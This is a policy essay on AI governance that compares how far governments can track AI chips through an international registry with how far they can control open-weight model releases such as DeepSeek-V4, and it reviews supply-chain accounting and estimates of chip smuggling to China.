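# Tracking AI Chips Internationally and Controlling Open-Source AI: What Each Can Achieve

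## Chips, weights and algorithms: three different things to control

Advanced AI systems depend on both hardware and information. The hardware is specialised processors, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The information includes the methods for building a model and the numbers the model learns during training. Governments that want to limit dangerous uses of AI, or to keep the most capable systems from a rival, can try to control either. A common argument holds that they can have much control only over the hardware, because an international body could track processors, but nobody can control software that a developer has put online for anyone to download.

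*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues at length for governing AI through hardware. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, *Artificial intelligence*, lead author Haydn Belfield contrasted hardware with data and algorithms, which he called "intangible and difficult to control". This contrast leaves out trained models, which are what people actually download. Trained models and algorithms are both information, but they spread in different ways, as one case shows.

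### From training run to public download

On 23 April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek posted its language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Hugging Face, a website that hosts most open models. The date is from the chipmaker NVIDIA's page about the model, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026).

Making such a model takes AI chips. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end processors designed for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. This excludes gaming cards, although some AI practitioners use them, as acknowledged in *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made that year.

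During training, the chips run the model over a vast body of text, measure how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that it predicts a little better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The finished weights are stored as a file. At four bits per weight, the format DeepSeek uses for most of them, 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 gigabytes. The real file is somewhat larger but still fits on a consumer hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware to load it can run or retrain the model.

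An algorithm is a method for building, training or running a model. DeepSeek published many of its methods in the same report, some in enough detail to copy. For example, one technique keeps training stable by making each row and column of a certain matrix add up to one. The report gives the equations, names the procedure that enforces the constraint, and specifies repeating it 20 times.

DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and share them, and others soon did. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes retraining all the parameters of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August Nvidia posted *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026), its compressed version of an updated V4-Pro. By mid-September another group was running the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on one server with four AMD accelerators (*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*,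 2026).

Models that anyone can download in this way are open-weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from closed-weight models, which customers can reach only through an API (a connection to the developer's servers), and from strictly open-source models, whose developers also share the training data and code. Everyday usage is looser. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* calls the model "fully open source", but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* finds no information on its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 selected model entries, classed 27 as open-weight and only 14 as open-source or reproducible. The weights matter most for control because they are what a user needs to run the model.

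### Measuring compute

Compute, short for computing power, can mean a total or a rate. The total is the number of arithmetic operations a job takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so the estimate is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. This excludes the training rounds after the main run, which taught the model particular skills.

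The rate is operations per second, and it describes hardware. Since chips differ widely in speed, a plain count of them means little, and analysts convert them to H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by how much 8-bit arithmetic they can perform, a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it uses the chips' specifications on paper, and real performance can differ.

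Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The figure dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and chip sales have continued since. Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which differ from the H100 mainly in memory, so its cluster was equivalent to roughly 3,000 H100s, or about one five-thousandth of the January total. A monitoring body that could account for 99.9% of the world's AI computing capacity would still miss enough to train five such models at once.

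Regulators use compute thresholds, the amounts of compute above which a rule applies, to decide which models and data centres to scrutinise. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one for each. Developers had to notify the government of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and owners had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the second limit would take just under twelve days at full speed to reach the first, and real training runs would take longer because chips rarely sustain their peak rate. The EU's AI Act also sets a training threshold.

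Such thresholds spare small developers, but they are only a rough measure of danger. The American order had a separate limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general limit, because a narrow model can be risky at a much smaller size. The general limit can also miss capable models. On the estimate above, V4-Pro's main training run took a tenth of that limit, but DeepSeek judged the model's reasoning to be only three to six months behind the best closed models of the time.

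### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues ascribe four properties to compute that make it a good handle for policy.

Computing power is detectable because large-scale AI work needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and while one user's job occupies the chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making most of the advanced chips.

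Detectability needs a qualification. It belongs to big clusters, and the single server that ran V4-Flash would not stand out in any office building.

The same authors rated the other ingredients of AI, and its product, on the four properties. Their ratings for chips, trained models and algorithms were these:

| Property | AI chips | Trained models (weights) | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
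| Excludability | High | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Low | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | High | High | Medium |

Chips score highest on all four rows, as the common argument would predict. Weights and algorithms differ on three of the four, and the "medium" for the excludability of weights covers two different cases. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, excludability is high, because customers send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back without holding the weights, and the developer can refuse any customer. This depends on keeping the weights secure, and Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal them. After publication, excludability is close to nil. Publication also makes supply less concentrated. DeepSeek was the only source of V4-Pro until April, and by the end of August Nvidia was distributing its own edition.

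Weights rate "low" for quantifiability because nobody can count the copies, even though anyone with the file can count the parameters exactly. The parameter count is also a weak guide to ability. DeepSeek found that the base version of V4-Flash beat that of an earlier model, V3.2, on most of the company's internal tests despite a leaner design.

An algorithm may have no file to guard. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 and released smaller ones first. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that independent researchers built their own version, OpenGPT2, from OpenAI's technical reports alone. Companies also use methods developed elsewhere. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) that it credits to other researchers' work of 2024. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption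 method, and failed. Sastry and colleagues cite that failure as a warning to anyone who hopes to contain an algorithm.

Secrecy helps for a while. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, gave no details of the model's architecture or training method. But an engineer who worked on a secret method still knows it after changing employers, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state can do about that. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote, made a similar point about AI in general, writing that its "major evolutions occur in the minds of human beings".

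That goes too far, because the first groups to replicate GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had either plenty of computing power or large grants from those who did. Algorithms can't be used to train a model without chips. Someone who has the weights can skip the expensive training and needs only enough hardware to run the model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate that running DeepSeek-V3, V4's predecessor, takes eight H200s, or about $256,000 plus the cost of servers. So algorithms are harder to contain than weights, but a stranger can do less with them.

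### Two propositions and four senses of control

The common argument comes down to two propositions:

1. An international body can track AI chips.
2. Nobody can control open-source distribution.

Tracking chips here means keeping a chip registry that records each chip's identity, owner and location and is updated at every transfer. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that governing compute in general is feasible. Sastry and colleagues are more tentative about the registry. They present it as an idea to explore, and leave open how to give every chip a unique identifier at a reasonable cost without damaging the chip.

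The proposition about open-source distribution does not distinguish weights from algorithms, or the developer's decision to publish from the copying that follows. "Nobody" is too strong for the decision to publish, which the developer controls.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "control", which has at least four meanings in this debate. The weakest is knowing who has something and where it is. A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is supposed to be. The existence of an open-weight model is public, but a copy on a private machine is difficult or impossible to monitor, as Solaiman and colleagues point out.

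Preventing means stopping something before it happens. A manufacturer can decline to ship a chip, and a developer can decline to publish a model. Knowing is different from preventing, because even a perfect record of a forbidden sale does not stop it.

Access to a chip or an API can be revoked. The authorities can seize a chip, a cloud company can cut off a customer who rents one, and a developer can close an account on its API. But according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, customers can either download Large 3 or use it through Mistral's service, and closing an account doesn't affect a copy the customer has already downloaded.

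The prospect of punishment can deter people from an act even when the authorities can neither block nor undo it. Copyright, contracts and criminal law restrain the copying of information in this way, though imperfectly, and Sastry and colleagues expect them to be weakest across borders. Deterrence also requires knowing who broke the rules. A registry could help by showing which owner was responsible for a missing chip.

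The two propositions therefore set different standards. The one about chips is only that it is possible to know where they are, while the one about open-source distribution is most convincing if it means that no one can reverse a release. Even if both are true, a government could still be able to deter a developer from publishing, and it could be unable to stop a chip whose location it knows.

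## Counting AI chips from the factory to the buyer

A registry of AI chips could build on the records that manufacturers, assemblers and sellers already keep of the chips they handle. These records are most complete near the factory, where a few firms deal with almost every advanced chip. They become less complete as chips pass through assemblers and resellers on the way to a data centre.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

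An AI chip begins as a pattern that a lithography machine projects onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, turns most of the world's advanced wafers into dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that do the computing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data to the die fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. TSMC then mounts dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. This step, called advanced packaging, produces the finished AI chip.

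A server maker then builds the chips into machines, often eight to a server or 72 to a rack. One or more distributors or resellers may handle the machines before they reach a data centre.

| Step | Who holds records | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | ASML and the chip factory | Machines, which set a ceiling on wafer output |
| Wafer | Mostly TSMC | Wafers, working dies and rejects |
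| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks shipped to each customer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and the chip's designer | Finished chips |
| Server maker | Dell, Supermicro and others | Chips received and servers shipped |
| Distributor | The distributor, and customs if the goods cross a border | Servers in the warehouse, against invoices |
| Reseller | The reseller, if it keeps good books | Servers in stock, against invoices |
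| Data centre | The operator and the chips' owner | Chips in racks, spares and dead chips |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, bases its case for chip tracking on the first four rows. Few enough companies make the machines, memory and packages for inspectors to watch them all, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

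AI chips are much easier to count at some of these steps than at others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component goes to the four leading American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. They used only about 11% of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, because phones, PCs and networking equipment need the same kind of wafer. But they take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, and they used nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. An inspector at a wafer plant would have to pick out AI dies from a much larger number of other chips. Most of the packaging line's output is AI chips, so that is the natural place to open a record for each one.

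Inspectors can then check the packaging plant's figures against the memory makers'. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. If the memory makers report delivering 28.8 million gigabytes for B300s, the plant cannot have made more than 100,000 of them. If the plant reports 90,000, someone has to show where the memory for the other 10,000 went. More than one company would have to file false reports to cheat on this check.

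Counts are less reliable for defective dies, because a plant can report working dies as scrap. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put TSMC's yield, the share of dies that work, at 90% on one older process. A plant that makes a million dies could hide 10,000 working ones by understating its yield by one percentage point. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects and watch the plant destroy them.

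After selling a chip, its designer often doesn't know where it ends up. Companies such as Nvidia record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chip. One 2023 estimate was that only 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from complete servers it sold itself, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the rest. Google's supply chain is shorter. Broadcom supplies its TPUs, and until recently Google was the only direct customer.

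Governments can fill some of the gap by checking shipments at the border. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

A record of the buyer's name may not show who controls the buyer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records and other public documents to study chip shipments. It reports that one importer, Megaspeed, brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and had a web of owners who may have ties to China. A registry that recorded only the company on the invoice would have listed Megaspeed correctly without showing who controlled it.

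### How a registry would work

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories. This leaves a gap because a registry covers only the chips entered in it. If a factory leaves some out, honest reporting further down the supply chain won't add them back.

In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten favour, the authorities follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. By default, the authorities refuse any transfer outside the scheme.

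Each chip needs a unique identifier. A serial number on the casing is cheap, but a smuggler can copy it onto another chip. A secret key inside the circuitry is harder to copy, and could also support the location checks described in a later section. The registry also needs a rule for what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors. As Epoch AI points out, he was counting dies, and each finished Blackwell chip contains two. If some companies reported dies and others reported finished chips, the registry's totals would be meaningless.

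Whenever a chip changed hands, the seller and the buyer would both report it. If only one of them did, that would be a reason to investigate. Trade statistics already allow a crude version of this comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with smuggling, but the totals do not identify individual servers. With serial numbers, investigators could trace such a mismatch to particular machines and to the last company that signed for them.

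Most chips travel inside servers, so each server's entry would list the chips it contained. A technician who replaced a faulty chip would have to update the list.

Auditors would not need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a site's list are missing, and an inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance of discovering it, whether the site holds 50,000 chips or 500,000. If 0.1% are missing, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks. Because the inspector draws the sample from the list, this method can't reveal unlisted chips. An owner could also bring chips back from a secret site for an announced visit, which is a reason to make some visits without warning.

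The registry would need to track dead chips as carefully as new ones. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so owners would regularly retire chips for legitimate reasons. An owner could also easily remove a working chip from the registry by falsely reporting it dead. To prevent this, the registry could keep each chip on its owner's account until an inspector or approved recycler confirmed its destruction.

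Chips sold before the registry opened are harder to cover because the registry would have to rely on owners to declare them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, then a year after the registry opened, these older chips would make up only about 40% of all the AI computing power ever sold, and after two years about 16%. But an undeclared cluster would still have as much computing power as before.

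### Balancing the books

With reports of production and transfers, the registry could calculate how many chips each country ought to have:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Inspectors then compare the result with what they find. Here is a year's account for an imaginary country:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 |
| Plus production | 10,000 |
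| Plus imports | 60,000 |
| Minus exports | 25,000 |
| Minus retirements | 5,000 |
| **Expected stock** | **240,000** |
| Stock found by inspectors | 231,000 |
| **Gap** | **9,000** |

Some or all of a 9,000-chip gap may have causes other than theft. Suppose 6,000 of the chips arrived in December and are still in warehouses, and data centres threw out another 1,000 dead chips without reporting it. That leaves 2,000 to explain. If they are Nvidia B200s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, they amount to about 4,500 H100-equivalents, 50% more than the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 3.

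The missing 2,000 chips might also never have existed, since an opening count that was 1% too high would produce the same gap. The main weakness of starting from declarations is that an error in the opening stock carries over every year until someone finds it.

Chips in transit would constantly complicate a worldwide count. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, gives figures for five leading designers that add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If chips took one month to get from delivery to installation, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be delivered but not yet installed at any moment. Epoch AI puts that delay at weeks or months, on top of the time it takes to assemble the servers. A useful registry would therefore need to record which warehouse each chip was in, and for how long.

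The calculation can also detect a missing chip only if the chip was recorded in the first place. Suppose the imaginary country really made 15,000 chips, reported 10,000 and hid the other 5,000. The expected stock and the stock that inspectors found would both be 5,000 too low, so the gap between them would not change. To find the hidden chips, inspectors need evidence from earlier in the supply chain, such as the memory that went into them.

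Epoch AI has done a rough version of that calculation for components, using only public information. It estimates the world's supply of HBM and subtracts what the four American designers used. In the last quarter of 2024 the remainder rose to about 38% of supply, which Epoch AI finds consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new American export controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers that December. So the method can detect a very large event. But the remainder also includes unused capacity, purchases by other chip designers and errors in the estimates, and Epoch AI advises against treating it as precise.

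### How much public data already cover

Outsiders have also estimated who owns the finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on Epoch AI's ownership data, write that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the specific companies that own them. Chinese customers as a group own another 1.12 million, and other owners, some of them unknown, have the remaining 3.36 million.

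These figures almost certainly count H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at the equivalent of around five million H100s, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The Epoch AI changelog implies the same total, since it describes an error of around one million H100-equivalents as about 5%. China's 1.12 million is 5.5% of 20.2 million, which is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power.

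The difference between computing power and the number of chips matters for a registry, which has to list physical chips. The roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner could be 4.5 million H100s or about two million B200s. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips but as much as two-thirds of the computing capacity. The two measures can also grow at different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents.

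The researchers also estimated who owns the chips rather than tracing individual ones. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Nvidia has disclosed that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, and converts the revenue into numbers of chips. This method gives a good estimate of how much computing power Microsoft owns, but it can't identify Microsoft's individual chips or the countries they are in.

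Most of the unnamed owners are also familiar kinds of organisation. Epoch AI expects the largest group to be smaller cloud companies specialising in AI, of which there are at least dozens. Others are businesses, national laboratories and projects backed by governments outside the United States. A registry could identify many of them simply by requiring them to register.

The estimates are too coarse to reveal a missing cluster. Huang's figure for Blackwell sales outside China up to October 2025 comes to three million chips, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. The difference of 460,000 chips is equivalent to about a million H100s. In April 2026 Epoch AI also found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners, which had inflated the world total by about another million. Each discrepancy is nearly as large as the whole stock that Epoch AI attributes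 to Chinese buyers through official channels. Manufacturers' records would remove most of this uncertainty, which is a strong argument for giving a monitoring body access to them.

The best public source on where chips are located is Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026. Epoch AI combines customs records with data on domestic production, and estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves around 18% for the rest of the world.

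The 10% for China and the 5% in the ownership data measure different things. The 5% covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels up to the end of 2025, wherever those chips are. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise it to almost 9%. The remaining difference could come from the later date of the customs estimate or from errors in either figure.

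Customs data rely on international product codes, which are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas. Chips inside other goods may not appear in the data as chips. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that around 10% of the world's production of chips of all kinds enters the United States inside phones, computers, dishwashers and other products.

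AI chips usually cross borders inside servers, so an analyst has to estimate the number of chips in a shipment from its value. This estimate is uncertain because prices vary. HSBC estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips sells for $3 million, while Apple reportedly paid up to $4 million. A $300 million shipment could therefore contain anywhere from 5,400 to 7,200 chips. Customs data can show that most AI chips go to the United States, but an inspector would need serial numbers to confirm that a particular thousand chips had arrived.

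### China's separate supply chain

All of these methods work best for chips that pass through TSMC and the three big memory makers. China is building a supply chain that avoids those companies. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC now manufactures most of Huawei's chips. The Ascend 950PR also has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory made in China, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. A registry that relied on records in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have no entry for such a chip.

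Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI rates Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, at roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reaches a similar estimate from much more generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

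Even so, Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and Chinese factories can barely keep up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

Memory is the main limit on what Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, mostly because Nvidia is growing so fast. Manufacturing is another limit. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited reported yields below 50% at SMIC, compared with the 90% they gave for TSMC on the same process.

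The claim that chip supply is concentrated therefore still holds worldwide. Huawei's 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 were about 3% of Voronoi's total for the five designers. But in China, Epoch AI reported in April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' specifications on paper. Records from the Western supply chain are therefore least complete for China, the main target of American export controls.

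Even a small share of a very large market is a lot of chips. In late 2025, Huawei was producing about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year. If inspectors could measure that output only to within 10%, they could miss enough chips in a single year for more than 15 clusters like Mistral's.

A ten per cent margin of error in counting AI chips would be optimistic today. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei's volumes, but has better information on Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose annual report gives the number of units it produced and sold. The Council on Foreign Relations' aggressive case for Huawei's 2025 output was 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque.

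The two supply chains have not been fully separate. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to Huawei shell companies after American controls took effect. TSMC maintains that it complied with the rules. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimates that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, only some of them in violation of the rules. It adds that Huawei stockpiled dies and HBM before the controls took effect.

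TSMC must have known how many dies it made, so a registry's count at the factory would have been correct. If the estimate is right, the mistake was about who the customer was. The case also makes Huawei's output harder to estimate, because a researcher who looked only at SMIC's capacity would miss the chips that Huawei could build from imported dies.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that states halt untracked production. They argue that factories for frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. That may well be true, but SMIC's plants are already known, and the difficulty is getting inside them, which requires China's agreement. Export controls have limited how many chips China can make, but they have also pushed Chinese buyers towards suppliers whose records foreign governments cannot see. Without access to SMIC and the Chinese memory makers, an international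 registry would have to estimate China's production.

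## What smuggling and rented computing show about tracking by paperwork

No international registry of AI chips exists yet. The nearest thing to a trial of one is the American system of export controls, which since October 2022 has relied on licences, customs records and checks by sellers to keep advanced chips out of China. Smugglers have evaded these controls by lying about who the buyers are and where the chips are going. Chinese companies have also got around them without lying, by renting chips in other countries.

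### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for AI chips bound for China that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then made two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the restricted models. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology.

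BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries because it had seen Chinese entities use third countries to get restricted goods (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200. The American government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but then China limited imports of it. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for chips as strong as the H200. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

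Policy towards third countries was just as unsteady. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. This let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy chips without a licence until the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) closed the gap a year later, in guidance dated 31 May. It was unclear how many chips they had bought by then, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

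Under the American system, a seller has to find out who will use its chips and where. It needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the chips are going to a restricted user. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. But sellers and owners did not have to notify BIS every time a chip changed hands abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended such a requirement in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The American experience is therefore direct evidence about licences and seller checks, but only indirect evidence about a registry that follows each chip.

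### Estimating a hidden trade

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Epoch AI first added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations. By the end of 2025, these covered about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. That is about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the total. Courts have tested very little of it, and Epoch AI cites a plea deal for only one case, which involved 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of the total.

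Adding up allegations doesn't measure smuggling, because some allegations may be false, some chips may never have reached China, and some smugglers have escaped notice. Epoch AI therefore built two models that take opposite approaches to estimating the amount of smuggling.

The diversion model starts with the allegations. In simplified form, it is:

smuggled computing power = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

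Suppose 150,000 of the allegedly smuggled H100-equivalents really reached China. If investigators have detected 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they have detected 25%, Epoch AI's central assumption, the total is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. The full model has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly all of that interval.

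Nobody has measured that rate. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals. This argument is reasonable but hardly narrows the range. Epoch AI's 90% interval for detection is 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note.

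The resale model uses evidence from China, where it is legal to sell chips that the United States has restricted, so brokers advertise and some talk to reporters. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales the result up, assuming that brokers handle about 82% of the trade and buyers arrange the rest themselves. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

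Epoch AI combines the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled, while at the bottom, investigators would already know about most of the smuggling. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for almost a hundred clusters like the one Mistral used to train Large 3.

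The rough agreement between the models gives only limited support to their estimates, because some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both, and both depend on guesses about what prosecutors and reporters miss.

Two other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 770,000 chips |
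| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk and re-export some of them. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns these data are probably unreliable.

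The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's resale model borrows from the CNAS method. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ mostly about which chips smugglers moved in 2025. Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their total computing power is 47% higher because it assumes that more of them were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

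New evidence can also change these figures a great deal. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

### How the records failed

That case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), including a co-founder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced two arrests and described the third defendant as a fugitive. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the company is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators.

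Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, which were then repackaged and sent on to China in unmarked boxes (The Washington Times, 2026). Officials quoted by Fox News say the scheme used false documents and staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors. The alleged total is $2.5 billion. Epoch AI points out that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, although prosecutors also say that most of what the company ordered for the defendants went there.

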